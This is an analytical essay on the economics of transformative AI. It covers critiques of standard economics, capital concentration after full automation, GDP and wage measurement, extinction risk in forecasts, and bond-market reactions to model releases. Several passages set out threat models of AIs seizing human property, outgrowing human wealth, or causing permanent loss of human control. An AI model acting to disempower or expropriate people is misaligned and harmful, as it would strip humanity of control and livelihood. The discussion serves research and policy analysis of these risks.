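### Does studying economics make this harder to see?

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argues that economics courses teach ideas that work well for most purposes but make people worse at thinking about AGI. He uses "AGI" to mean chips, software and robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding and running companies. One of his examples is the split between labour and capital. He says it leads students to class AGI as capital, like injection-moulding machines, and stop asking what goals it might have.

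Another assumption is that markets settle into equilibrium. When a country gains workers, wages need not fall in the long run, because there is always more to do. When factories make more of a product, experience lowers its cost. Byrnes points out that AGI combines these two effects. As AGI becomes more plentiful, it finds more to do and becomes cheaper to make, so the market never reaches equilibrium. His precedent is humanity, which grew from a few thousand individuals to 8 billion people with an $80 trillion economy.

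He also objects to using GDP growth as a stand-in for change, and to the emphasis on trade. The textbook proofs that trade is better than isolation don't show that it is better than killing people and taking their belongings, which is sometimes more profitable for whoever is strong enough.

A commenter replied that a market is in equilibrium whenever the current price balances supply and demand, however fast both are growing. That is right, but it doesn't undermine Byrnes's main point, because growth in Korinek and Suh's model speeds up to 18 percent a year with every market in balance. His point about force is harder to answer because the wage models don't include force, and workers in them can lose their jobs or bargaining power but never their savings.

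Other commenters doubted that economics is to blame. One wrote that scepticism about superintelligence is common throughout academia and that a growing number of economists work on transformative AI. Byrnes accepted that computer scientists and neuroscientists make similar mistakes and said he had overdone the sarcasm. But two economists agreed with him about their colleagues. One of them also wrote under Kulveit's post that reviewers' dislike of unfamiliar set-ups makes papers on transformative AI a "nightmare" to publish.

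The survey by Karger and colleagues is a rough test of whether training in economics makes forecasters cautious. Told to assume rapid AI progress, economists forecast growth of 3.5 percent in 2050 and AI experts forecast 5.3 percent. Economists forecast less growth, as Byrnes would expect, but both forecasts are much further from explosive growth than from each other. Training in economics therefore explains at most a small part of the caution.

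Some economists dropped these assumptions years ago. Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2018) set out to model people and machines on equal terms and to explain property rights rather than assume them. It also asked whether a working economy needs humans. Kulveit names Korinek as an economist who avoids the mistakes. Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) surveys how AI agents might deal with people and each other, and what institutions their markets would need.

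### A test case: who owns everything in the 22nd century?

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, the essay to which Kulveit gave one chance in a hundred, caused wide argument when it appeared at the end of 2025. It is by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They think Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, was wrong about the past but would hold if robots could do every job. In the past, as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose, because a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Robots that can do every job don't need workers, so they would stay useful however many there were. The share of income going to their owners would approach 100 percent, and nothing would reverse the concentration of wealth.

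The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of those shares and the poorer half own 1 percent. Trammell and Patel suggest that after full automation the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income Gini recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

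Unequal returns would then push inequality higher. If one family's wealth grows by 10 percent a year and another's by 8 percent, the ratio between their fortunes grows about sixfold in a century. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep, worldwide tax on capital, or something close to it, could prevent extreme inequality. They don't predict poverty, and they note that wages might be very high.

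In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists eight premises from which he agrees the conclusion follows as "basic math", but he rejects the world they describe. Four of the premises are unstated: that the universe goes on supporting human life, that people hold most of the capital, that they make their own investment decisions sensibly, and that everyone respects private property without limit. All four depend on people keeping control, so they hold or fail together. The technology writer Ben Thompson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found it odd to imagine AI with such powers still obeying people and the property law of 2025.

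People could also lose their share without any theft. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares humanity to the landed aristocracy on the eve of the Industrial Revolution, which owned almost everything and lived on rents. Kulveit, replying to Trammell and Patel, uses Beren's argument that fast technological change creates new kinds of capital and that AIs would know better than people which ones to buy. Suppose AIs start with 1 percent of all wealth and earn 15 percent a year while people earn 5 percent. After about 50 years, AIs would own half of all wealth, but human wealth would have grown more than elevenfold. Whether that outcome is bad depends on whether one cares more about humanity's share or about how comfortably people live. Their comfort might suffer too if richer AIs bid up the price of land and food.

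Guive Assadi defends the idea that people would at least keep what they have. In *The case for AI property rights*, he proposes letting AIs own property, so that they would have something to lose if the legal system collapsed. Any AI that helped to seize people's property would have to fear losing its own next. He told AXRP, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), that this could work even if people did no useful work and lived entirely on their investments, because seizing those investments might disrupt capital markets more widely. Mowshowitz answers that owners have often robbed a weaker group while respecting one another's property. Assadi's defence therefore works only if AIs cannot distinguish human owners from themselves, which seems doubtful because the difference is so easy to see.

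Trammell and Patel's own defence concerns democracy. They argue that people would lose the power that comes from being necessary for production, but that the power to cause destruction might remain widespread. Kulveit replied that biological weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state run on machines, and that a government facing such threats would have a reason to want fewer people around. His reply is more convincing, although it doesn't rule out other ways of keeping a government answerable to voters.

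Another defence is that the essay never claimed to cover all this. Trammell and Patel say they aim to explore what follows from Piketty's model in a world where capital drives growth, the kind of narrow analysis Kulveit approves of. But they also advise readers to start accumulating capital early and take unusual risks, and tell governments what to tax. People can act on that advice only if the unstated conditions hold. A commenter proposed a one-line disclaimer that the essay assumes AI does what people intend and that markets and law survive.

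Kulveit thought even that was too vague. He described a philanthropist who sets up an AI-run foundation to advance science and reinvest its earnings. The AIs do exactly what their founder intended and nobody breaks the law, but no person ever receives the income. Trammell and Patel themselves expect a growing share of income to go to foundations and trusts. A more useful condition for a household income forecast is therefore that people receive, and can spend, a stated share of capital income.

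### GDP when one good becomes nearly free

The measures have problems of their own, even if people stay in charge. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth in each good, weighted by the share of spending that goes on it:

$$g = \sum_i s_i\, g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the growth in the quantity of good $i$ and $s_i$ is its share of spending. If a good takes 20 percent of spending, producing 1 percent more of it adds 0.2 percent to GDP. The choice of weights hardly matters while prices move together. It matters enormously when one price collapses.

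Suppose an economy produces only legal documents and haircuts, starting with 50 of each at $10 apiece. Each year, AI doubles the output of documents and cuts their price by 60 percent, so spending on them falls by a fifth. The number of haircuts grows by 1 percent a year, and their price stays at $10. The table compares growth measured at the original prices, at year 20 prices, and by the method US statisticians use, which averages the results at each year's old and new prices and then links the years.

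| | Documents' share of spending at start of year | Growth at original prices | Growth by the US method | Growth at year-20 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50% | 51% | 39% | 1.0% |
| Year 6 | 24% | 97% | 18% | 1.0% |
| Year 11 | 9% | 99.9% | 7% | 1.0% |
| Year 20 | 1% | 100% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Output after 20 years | | 524,000 times as large | 10 times as large | 1.2 times as large |

All three columns describe the same documents and the same haircuts. Under the US method, growth falls from 39 to 2 percent even though AI's progress never slows. A forecast of 2 percent growth for year 20 would be correct, but it would not mean that AI had stalled.

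Measuring GDP at the original prices would be no better. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. At the old price of juice, GDP would rise enormously, but people would gain only free orange juice. He argues that the problem is more basic than the choice of weights, because GDP tracks well-being reliably only if everyone wants the same mix of goods and would still want that mix with twice the money. In practice, people buy different things as they get richer.

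In one of his examples, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5 percent a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and performances grow by 1 percent a year. People are better off, since they have as much food as before and music too. But as food becomes plentiful, they value extra music more than extra food, so spending shifts to quartets and GDP growth falls towards 1 percent. If the quartets later disappear, GDP ends up lower than if nobody had invented them, even though the amount of food is the same.

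This makes GDP unreliable for comparing possible futures. Trammell accepts that it works well for comparing countries in the same year, or years in the same country. He doubts that it can show which of two technological paths would leave people better off in 20 years, because AI that invents many new goods could improve lives while slowing GDP growth. Anthropic's model avoids this problem because its formula for output implicitly assumes that people always want the same mix of goods. That shortcut seems reasonable for a forecast to 2030, but not for one to 2050.

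Trammell's forecast shows that GDP growth would be a poor guide to a fully automated economy. An octopus can multiply itself about 250,000-fold in a year, and he sees no reason why robots couldn't reproduce at least as fast, so his natural central case is growth six or seven orders of magnitude above today's. Yet he also gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, holds GDP growth to within about ten times its current rate. After also allowing for new goods, he gives even odds that growth peaks above or below about ten times today's rate.

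*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), however, argues that statistical agencies should capture the gains from AI about as well as they capture GDP now, because a technology able to replace labour widely could have far larger effects than computers did. It adds that the measurement problem is a reason to be more uncertain about growth. Free services such as chatbots are a smaller problem, because economists can estimate their value by asking people how much money they would accept to give them up.

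### Does it count if AI uses it?

The weighting problem already appears in the US figures. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) imagine all data centres and AI laboratories on an island that buys electricity and human labour from the mainland. The island's "AI GDP" is what it produces minus what it buys. For 2025, they add $110 billion of computing used to develop models to $164 billion of AI services, subtract $23 billion for power and labour, and get about $251 billion, roughly the revenue of US passenger airlines.

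That total grew by 145 percent in a year. Adjusted for quality, it grew by about 2,600 percent, because the price of a given level of AI performance was falling by 94 percent a year. At 2023 prices, the island's 2025 output would be worth $31 trillion, about as much as the US economy produces, but customers paid less than a hundredth of that. The adjustment relies on benchmark scores, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that nobody knows how closely those scores track economic value. If all the improvement had passed into finished goods, it would have added at most 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025.

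Most of this activity is invisible in GDP because national accounts are built around people. When a law firm buys AI services, statisticians treat them as an input and count only the finished legal advice. As Korinek put it in 2018, machines are objects that absorb investment, while people are agents who consume. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* explains that he suggested treating the two alike because both "absorb scarce resources" and contribute to the economy. In a later lecture, he described an economy that could run "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines".

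In an economy run largely by AI, measured output depends on whether the electricity and chips that AIs use for their own purposes are counted. Suppose people consume $100 billion of goods a year and AI-run companies invest $900 billion in more data centres. The next year, people consume $110 billion and the companies invest $1,800 billion. GDP includes investment, so it rises by 91 percent. If the data centres only ever build more data centres, their cost is better seen as upkeep, and output for people rises by 10 percent. Economists normally count investment because they expect it to eventually provide something for someone to consume, which these data centres would never do.

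Byrnes considers the question mere bookkeeping. He compares it to slavery, under which the food given to enslaved farm workers was presumably a cost of production, like fuel for a tractor. If the workers became legally free but lived exactly as before, the same food would count as consumption and GDP would jump. He would rather ask directly what AIs and people are doing. A commenter replied that a model needs to include the reasons for spending, because investors who expected a return would mark down their assets if a company gave up on profit.

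Whether the usual measures remain useful depends on the decision they inform. Korinek and McKelvey warn that a finance ministry working from ordinary accounts will underestimate the risk to its revenue from taxes on wages and won't be able to estimate how much a tax on AI would raise. The ministry needs to know the size of the machine economy. An official responsible for living standards needs to know what people consume, and adding machines' purchases to that figure would hide it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* likewise recommends keeping GDP for the questions it suits and publishing other accounts next to it, without merging them into a new total.

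### When wages stop tracking household income

For about 250 years, wages have been a good guide to how people live. Korinek attributes this to scarcity. Machines and technology multiplied faster than people did, which made human work valuable and raised living standards in advanced countries about twentyfold. But pay is only one part of what a household has to spend:

$$y = wh + k + t$$

where $w$ is the hourly wage, $h$ the hours of paid work, $k$ the income from property, and $t$ public payments minus taxes. The wage is a good guide to $y$ if hours are steady and the other two terms are small or move with pay.

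Suppose a family has $60,000 of pay, $5,000 from investments and $5,000 in net public payments. If the wage falls by 40 percent, the family loses $24,000. Its other income would have to rise from $10,000 to $34,000 to make up for that, and if it rose further, the family's total income would rise even though its wage had fallen. Pay can also fall while the hourly wage rises. If the hourly wage rises by 10 percent but only half as much work is available, the family's pay falls by 45 percent.

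In Anthropic's extreme scenario, knowledge workers earn 11.5 percent less in 2030 than they would in an economy without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. A knowledge worker who keeps her job has a higher total income if at least an eighth of it would otherwise have come from capital, provided her capital income grows as much as the country's. Part of that growth comes from newly built capital, so someone who only held on to her old shares would need a larger fraction. Most Americans get far less of their income from capital. According to Trammell and Patel, 42 percent own no shares at all, and about a quarter have no wealth or are in debt. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their homes, which automation would do little to make more productive.

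The real wage also has the weighting problem. In the economy of documents and haircuts, the average price level by the US method falls by about 94 percent over the 20 years. If a worker's pay fell from $20 to $10 an hour over the same period, statisticians would report that her real wage had risen eightfold. An hour's work would buy her about 90 million legal documents, but only one haircut instead of two. If rent stayed the same, as the price of haircuts did, her hourly pay would cover half as much of it as before. A forecast for people on low pay should therefore use the prices of what they mostly buy, especially housing and food.

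In Restrepo's model, wages stay constant in the long run while the economy grows without limit. The wage is then almost useless for estimating average income, because nearly all income comes from capital. For a person who owns no capital, the wage is still the best single guide to income until public payments exceed what she can earn.

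## How should a risk of extinction enter an economic forecast?

When wages stop tracking household income, a forecaster can switch to household income, but extinction would leave neither to measure. Forecasters handle that risk in one of three ways. They can ignore it, as Korinek and colleagues do. They can assign the economic figure a value in futures without people and include those futures in the average, as Karger and colleagues told their respondents to do. Or they can forecast only the futures without a catastrophe and state the chance of those futures next to the figure.

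### When ignoring the risk does no harm

Many decisions matter only if people survive. Suppose a college with a fixed budget must decide how many accounting and nursing places to offer. If nobody is alive in 2035, the split makes no difference. The college can therefore choose whatever works best in the futures where people survive, and a forecast that assumes survival, even without stating it, is enough for this decision.

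That defence fails when someone gives up something today for a later benefit. Suppose a course costs $20,000 and raises a worker's pay by $2,500 a year for ten years, or $25,000 in total. If she sees a 10 percent chance of extinction over the decade, spread evenly, the expected gain falls to about $23,600 and the course is still worth taking. At 35 percent, the expected gain falls just below the $20,000 cost. Most career choices would still make sense at the levels of risk that AI researchers usually mention, but she can check hers only if she has estimates of both her pay if people survive and the chance that they do.

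The defence of forecasts that assume survival also fails for any decision that changes the risk of extinction. A regulator who uses only these forecasts to compare two speeds of AI development will miss the main danger of the faster one.

### Why averaging fails for wages but works for welfare

One way to include extinction in a growth forecast is to count it as −100 percent growth and average it with the other outcomes. If there is a 95 percent chance of 2.5 percent growth and a 5 percent chance of extinction, the average is −2.6 percent, a severe slump that happens in neither case. The −100 percent figure is correct only if extinction happens during the period over which growth is measured. If everyone died in 2035, output would be zero in both 2045 and 2050, and growth between those years would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

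Wages have the same problem. The average wage is total pay divided by hours worked, so it is undefined when nobody works. Suppose a forecaster expects a wage of $40 an hour if humanity survives. If she enters zero for a 5 percent chance of extinction, she gets $38, which is not what she expects anyone to earn. If a treaty then halved the risk, her forecast would rise to $39, as if workers had got a raise. Unemployment, participation, the labour share and income per head are also ratios that would be undefined without people. Totals such as GDP would be zero, but averaging in that zero still mixes up how rich people will be with whether there will be any.

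Welfare is different, because a scale of welfare can include not being alive. Let $q_i$ be the chance of extinction in scenario $S_i$ and $u_i$ the welfare of people who survive it, with zero for no life at all. Expected welfare is then

$$W = \sum_i P(S_i)\,(1-q_i)\,u_i$$

Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 5 units of welfare, death is worth 0, and a new technology has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. To break even, the technology must raise the value of a year to 5 ÷ 0.8 = 6.25 if humanity survives. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare (0.69 in the standard logarithmic version), a 3.5-fold rise in income is enough. If extra income loses its value faster, so that welfare equals 6 minus the ratio of today's income to future income, welfare always stays below 6 and no rise in income can make up for the risk.

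*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs extinction against faster growth in a similar way and finds its results "extremely sensitive" to how much people dislike risk. Averaging therefore gives a meaningful answer for welfare, but one that depends heavily on a value judgement that labour-market data can't settle.

The best-known precedent is the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. It gave future people's welfare the same weight as that of people today, reduced only to reflect an assumed 0.1 percent chance each year that humanity would go extinct. The welfare of people living a century later therefore gets about 90 percent of the weight given to that of people today. Hubinger's minimum, 10 percent within a decade, is about ten times as high per year and would reduce that weight to 35 percent if it continued for a century. Stern could treat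 the risk as fixed because he mostly had external causes in mind, such as an asteroid strike. Governments may be able to change the risk from AI, so a fixed discount rate would leave out what could be the largest effect of their policies.

### How survival changes the odds

Forecasting conditional on survival avoids the meaningless averages, but it involves more than deleting the catastrophes. If one scenario is more dangerous than the others, fewer of the surviving futures belong to it. By Bayes' rule,

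$$P(S_i \mid \text{survival}) = \frac{P(S_i)\,(1-q_i)}{\sum_j P(S_j)\,(1-q_j)}$$

where $q_i$ now covers any catastrophe, including a permanent loss of human control. The table applies the rule to the economists' average odds in Karger and colleagues' survey. Those odds concern the verdict of an expert panel at the end of 2030, so they already assume that people are around to sit on it. The catastrophe risks are invented and cover the period from then until 2050.

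| Scenario | Economists' odds | Invented risk of catastrophe | Chance of scenario and survival | Odds given survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 0% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2% | 46.5% | 49.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 30% | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| Total | 100% | | 94.9% | 100% |

The chance of survival is 94.9 percent, and the probability of the rapid scenario falls from 14.0 percent to 10.3 percent given survival. This shift changes average growth more when the scenarios differ more. The economists' median growth forecasts for 2050 are 2.0, 2.8 and 3.5 percent across the three scenarios, so the new probabilities lower average growth only from 2.59 to 2.55 percent. For someone who expected 20 percent growth in the rapid scenario, the average would fall from 4.9 to 4.3 percent.

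The correction can make a dangerous technology look less disruptive. If the invented risk of extinction in the rapid scenario were 60 percent instead of 30, that scenario would make up only 6.2 percent of the surviving futures. The jobs forecast would then look more like business as usual, even though the chance of survival would have dropped to 90.7 percent. Readers can notice this only if they see the chance of survival alongside the jobs forecast.

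Forecasters who care about their records have a reason to publish only the odds of growth if humanity survives, and to leave out the risk of extinction. Anyone who checks a growth forecast in 2050 will be a survivor, so those odds will score best and nobody will penalize the omission.

### What the economists' percentiles reveal

Karger and colleagues' instructions make it possible to look for extinction risk in the answers themselves. A respondent who saw at least a 10 percent chance that human economic activity would cease should have entered −100 percent as her 10th percentile for growth. Very few can have done so. These are the 10th percentiles for 2050 in the rapid scenario:

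| Group | Median answer | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 1.0% | 0.0 to 2.0% |
| AI experts | 2.3% | 1.0 to 4.7% |
| Superforecasters | 1.0% | 0.0 to 2.1% |
| General public | 2.5% | 1.2 to 4.0% |

The typical economist therefore either put the chance of extinction below 10 percent or left it out of the forecast. The survey text supports the first reading, since it includes a rule for futures without people, which makes sense only if the forecasts cover them. The consistency checks also did not discourage economists from including extinction, because Karger and colleagues flagged only median growth forecasts outside −2 to 30 percent, and a 10th percentile of −100 percent would have passed.

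The text does not show, however, that respondents followed the rule. The rule applied "if you believe the question becomes invalid", and an economist who saw a 15 percent chance of extinction may not have thought this described her. In their written reasons, some respondents mentioned existential risk as something that could lower GDP, much like social unrest, which suggests they hadn't thought of it as the end of GDP.

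A risk just under 10 percent should also have affected the answers. If an economist put it at 9 percent, catastrophe would account for nine tenths of the probability below her 10th percentile. If she then entered 1.0 percent growth for that percentile, she would be implying only about a 1 percent chance of slower growth if people survived. Few economists would be so confident about a five-year average two decades away. The typical respondent probably had a much smaller risk in mind, or none.

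A separate question about the chance of catastrophe would have been clearer than relying on percentiles. With percentiles, the lower end of a forecaster's range becomes −100 if they put the risk at 10.1 percent, but not if they put it at 9.9 percent. Karger and colleagues could then also have asked for economic forecasts conditional on survival.

### How large is the risk?

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reports that the median respondent in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers saw a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Katja Grace and colleagues put similar questions to 2,778 researchers in 2023 and got medians of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording.

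In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and specialists first made forecasts alone, then argued about them in teams for months and revised them. Their forecasts barely converged. At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Prominent individuals give higher numbers, but these are personal judgements without published calculations. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk at up to 20 percent and Dario Amodei at 25 percent.

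| Who | What they estimated | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from any AI cause | No date | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through loss of control | No date | 10% |
| AI specialists in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Hinton | Extinction caused by AI | No date given | 10–20% |
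| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | No date given | 25% |
| Hubinger | Extinction caused by AI | 2036 | Over 10% |

The estimates vary partly because they cover different outcomes. Amodei's 25 percent could include a dictatorship in which nobody dies, and the surveys count permanent disempowerment as well as death. Some statements are also conditional. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has joined its board, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence "without more robust alignment". Readers can infer little about the overall risk from this unless he also says how likely people are to do so.

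Estimates can change with the wording of the question even when the event is nearly the same. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely to do so than all the ways combined. Yet the researchers' median for loss of control was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so individuals may not have been inconsistent, but a median that doubles when the question gets narrower is only a rough impression of the risk.

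Estimates of extinction risk also depend on who answers. People who fear AI are more likely to work on its safety and perhaps to answer surveys about its dangers. Superforecasters are chosen for their accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or so, where it is usually right to assume that little will change. That assumption led them to underestimate AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3 percent chance, and the specialists 8.6 percent, to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The superforecasters therefore estimated extinction risk while expecting much weaker AI than now exists, though their estimate wasn't necessarily too low, since fast progress need not be deadly. The two surveys of researchers also predate today's AI agents.

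The disagreement matters little for a forecast to 2030 but much more for one to 2050. Hubinger's minimum, spread evenly over the decade, implies about a 97 percent chance of surviving to the start of 2030, and he may well put that chance higher because he thinks current models pose little risk. The specialists' 3 percent by 2100, spread evenly, implies about a 99 percent chance of surviving to 2050, while anyone who agrees with Hubinger must put that chance below 90 percent. An economist has no special knowledge that would settle this, but she can publish the forecast conditional on survival alongside two or three estimates of the chance of survival, say whose they are, and let readers substitute their own.

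### Disasters that leave an economy behind

AI could also cause disasters that most people would survive, for example by helping someone release an engineered virus or shut down a power grid. In the tournament, the median specialist gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.1 percent. Those figures include extinction, but they are four to six times the estimates for extinction alone. People would still have jobs and wages after a lesser disaster, so a forecast conditional on survival should include such disasters in its range.

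Wages can be misleading in these futures. An economy might have output $Y = A\,L^{0.6}K^{0.4}$, where $L$ is labour and $K$ is capital. If a pandemic kills a tenth of the workers and leaves the buildings and machines intact, output falls by 6 percent but the wage rises by 4 percent, because each survivor has more capital to work with. If a cyberattack destroys a tenth of the capital and kills nobody, output and the wage both fall by 4 percent. Correctly including the pandemic would therefore raise a wage forecast. In practice, the disruption would probably lower wages for a while in both cases.

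Economists have studied such events as "rare disasters". In a 2006 paper on asset markets, Robert Barro counted 60 cases in the twentieth century in which a country's GDP per head fell by at least 15 percent, mostly in wars and depressions. His sample covered 35 countries, so each country had about a 1.7 percent chance of entering a disaster in any year. The average fall in GDP per head was 29 percent.

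At that rate, the chance of a disaster in any five-year period is about 8 percent. A forecast that reports only the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles could therefore leave out every disaster of Barro's kind and look almost the same. The United States had fewer such disasters than most countries in his sample, but the same problem would apply to a new danger from AI. A forecaster can avoid it by separately reporting the chance that GDP falls by more than 15 percent.

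A permanent loss of control counts as a catastrophe, so a forecast conditional on survival excludes it even if people are still alive and working. A forecaster can only estimate how likely that future is and cannot forecast wages in it.

### What interest rates should show

If investors expected AI either to transform growth or to kill everyone, their expectations might show up in financial prices. Chow and colleagues argue that both beliefs would raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Their starting point is the Ramsey rule:

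$$r = \rho + \frac{g}{\theta}$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate and $g$ is consumption growth. The term $\rho$ measures how much less people care about next year than this year, and $\theta$ measures how willing they are to shift spending between years. With $\rho$ at 1 percent and $\theta$ at 1, growth of 1 percent gives an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

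Suppose someone earns $50,000 and expects her income to grow by 30 percent a year. In ten years she would earn almost $690,000, so she would have little reason to save today and good reason to borrow. If everyone expects the same growth, borrowers must offer very high interest rates to find a lender. Expecting to die also raises interest rates, because people have little reason to save for years they won't live to see. In the formula, the yearly risk of extinction adds to $\rho$.

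High interest rates therefore can't show whether investors expect explosive growth or extinction. Hubinger's minimum extinction risk, about 1 percent a year, would raise the rate by about 1 percentage point, whereas a jump in growth from 1 to 30 percent would raise it by 29 points. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or inflation risk could easily hide a 1-point rise, so interest rates are a much better signal of explosive growth than of extinction.

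In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. In the 2023 paper, they tested the link between real rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts covering 89 countries. They found that real rates tend to be higher where and when forecasters expect faster growth. But that evidence comes from ordinary variation in growth, at rates far below 30 percent a year.

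The paper also describes exceptions to the link between growth and interest rates. Faster growth need not raise rates if people care only about their income relative to others', because growth that lifts everyone would then leave nobody feeling richer. Nor need it raise rates if AI keeps inventing goods worth saving for. In both cases, the danger of extinction would still push rates up. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) made a related objection, that "economic growth" is not really one thing.

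Disasters that people survive push interest rates down, because a safe bond still pays out afterward, when people badly need the money. The table shows the effect of a 2 percent yearly chance of each event, assuming that growth is otherwise zero and that a dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose income has halved.

| What might happen | Value of a dollar if it does | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
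| Nothing | – | 1.0% |
| Everyone dies | 0 | 3.1% |
| Everyone's income halves | 4 times as much | −4.7% |

Investors who fear that AI will wreck the economy push the interest rate in the opposite direction from those who fear that it will kill everyone. If the market contains both groups, the rate may barely move.

### What happened to bonds when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, used US government bond yields to look for changes in investors' beliefs. Their July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these releases instead of rising. The average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks.

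To see whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi compared the release dates with thousands of random sets of dates from the same years. After allowing for the number of bonds they tested, they found that changes this extreme within 15 trading days before or after a release would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. With a 30-day window on either side, the figure is 13 percent, which is weak evidence.

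They also sorted the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, and yields clearly fell. It moved later around the other 13, and yields showed no clear change. The result survives several checks, including dropping any one release, but dropping some combinations of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

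Taken at face value, the Ramsey logic implies that investors lowered their estimates of either future growth or the chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or an economy of unlimited plenty. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have had to lower expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points. Investors would have to have started out believing there was at least a one-in-four chance of an extreme outcome per decade, then lost most of that belief while AI improved rapidly. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

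One of their tests separates the effect of extinction risk from other effects. They compare the prices of an ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that pay out on the same date. Suppose the two cost $60 and $80. If investors come to see a 5 percent chance that everyone will be dead by then, both prices fall by 5 percent, to $57 and $76, and the ratio stays at 0.75. The ratio is in effect a forecast conditional on survival. Around the releases, it moved for bonds of nine years or longer, so a change in the perceived risk of extinction can't fully explain how prices moved, although it could explain part of it.

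Yields could fall while expected growth rises for several reasons. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. Those who hold safe bonds may expect to become poorer and so want to save more. The safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. In other models, the newly rich save much of their gains, or faster growth makes government debt safer. The last explanation fits the data less well, because the cost of insuring against a US default hardly changed around the releases.

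The response of yields to a model's release may also depend on who can use the model. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren finds that yields fall after releases of closed models but rise after releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Analyzing the two kinds of release together would hide part of the reaction.

Bond yields therefore suggest that investors take AI seriously, but neither yields nor corporate investment give forecasters a probability of survival to report with their forecasts. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are on course to roughly double that in 2026. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. This spending shows that the firms expect a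 great deal of growth if people survive, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely they think survival is, because they wouldn't have to repay their debts if everyone died.

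## How should catastrophic risk be weighed against labour-market analysis?

Governments have to divide money and legislative time between preventing a catastrophe and preparing for changes in jobs and pay, even though humanity's chance of survival can't be inferred from bond prices. Economists have to decide which of the two to study. Some people who fear extinction think jobs should count for very little in either decision.

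### The argument that catastrophe comes first

The argument for prioritising catastrophic risk has three premises: a catastrophe would be far worse than any upheaval in the labour market, the chance of one is too high to ignore, and effort can lower that chance. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, add that the damage would be irreversible. A country that handles mass unemployment badly can learn from its mistakes, but no one would be left to do so after extinction.

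US agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million, which means, for example, that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a danger that would probably kill one of them. At that rate, a 1 percent risk of death is as bad for a person as losing $100,000. Someone earning $80,000 would lose much less, $9,200 a year, from the 11.5 percent fall in knowledge workers' pay in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

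The $100,000 per person for a 1 percent risk of extinction is a single sum, while the pay cut recurs every year, so the two amounts are closer than they look. If the risk covers a decade, it comes to $10,000 a year, about the same as the pay cut. But everyone bears the risk, while some workers, such as electricians and cooks, earn a third more in the same scenario. Hubinger's minimum estimate of the risk is also ten times the 1 percent used here. For all 340 million Americans, even a 1 percent risk comes to $34 trillion, more than a year's GDP.

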